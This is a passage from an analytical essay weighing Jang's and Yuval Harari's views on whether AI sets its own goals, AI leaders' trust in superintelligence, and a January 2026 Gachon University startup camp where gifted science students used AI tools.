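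Jang offered no evolutionary argument for his position in the conversation. His general replicator theory arguably supports Harari's position more than his own, because artefacts can spread under it whether or not they benefit the people who copy them. If one company's recommendation system holds attention well, other companies will imitate it. Such systems can then change what people want without having any goals themselves, so it is less reassuring than Jang suggested that AI doesn't set goals.

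The theory also makes it harder to say why humans count as setting their own goals. Nobody chose to feel hunger or fear, which evolved because they helped genes to spread. Jang could reply that memes allow people to act against their genes, as when someone takes a vow of celibacy. But the idea of celibacy came from other people, much as an AI system's aims come from its developers. To keep the distinction between humans and AI, he would have to show that people can do something with the goals they receive that AI systems can't, such as question them and sometimes give them up.

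Jang and Harari agreed more about trust. Harari said AI leaders tell him they are hurrying despite the risks because they can't trust their human competitors. They also tell him they can trust a superintelligent AI. Jang called this a sharp insight, and it is close to his own complaint in *Radius of Empathy* that rival camps cannot see past their hostility. Jang also asked about biased data and inequality. Harari warned that two or three countries leading in AI could dominate the rest, as happened after the Industrial Revolution.

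Jang sounded more enthusiastic about AI in January 2026, when his college held a three-day camp for 43 students from eight of the country's high schools for gifted science students. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Gachon University to Host Startup Camp for Science Gifted High Schools*, the organisers planned to reveal the topics only on site, and teams would use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and NotebookLM to turn them into business models. Jang said the college wanted to show students "the limitless entrepreneurial world" that AI creates. He was publicising his own college's event, so the remark is weak evidence of his considered view. The exercise is closer to what he told Harari, since the students had to decide what was worth building and used the AI tools to help work out how.
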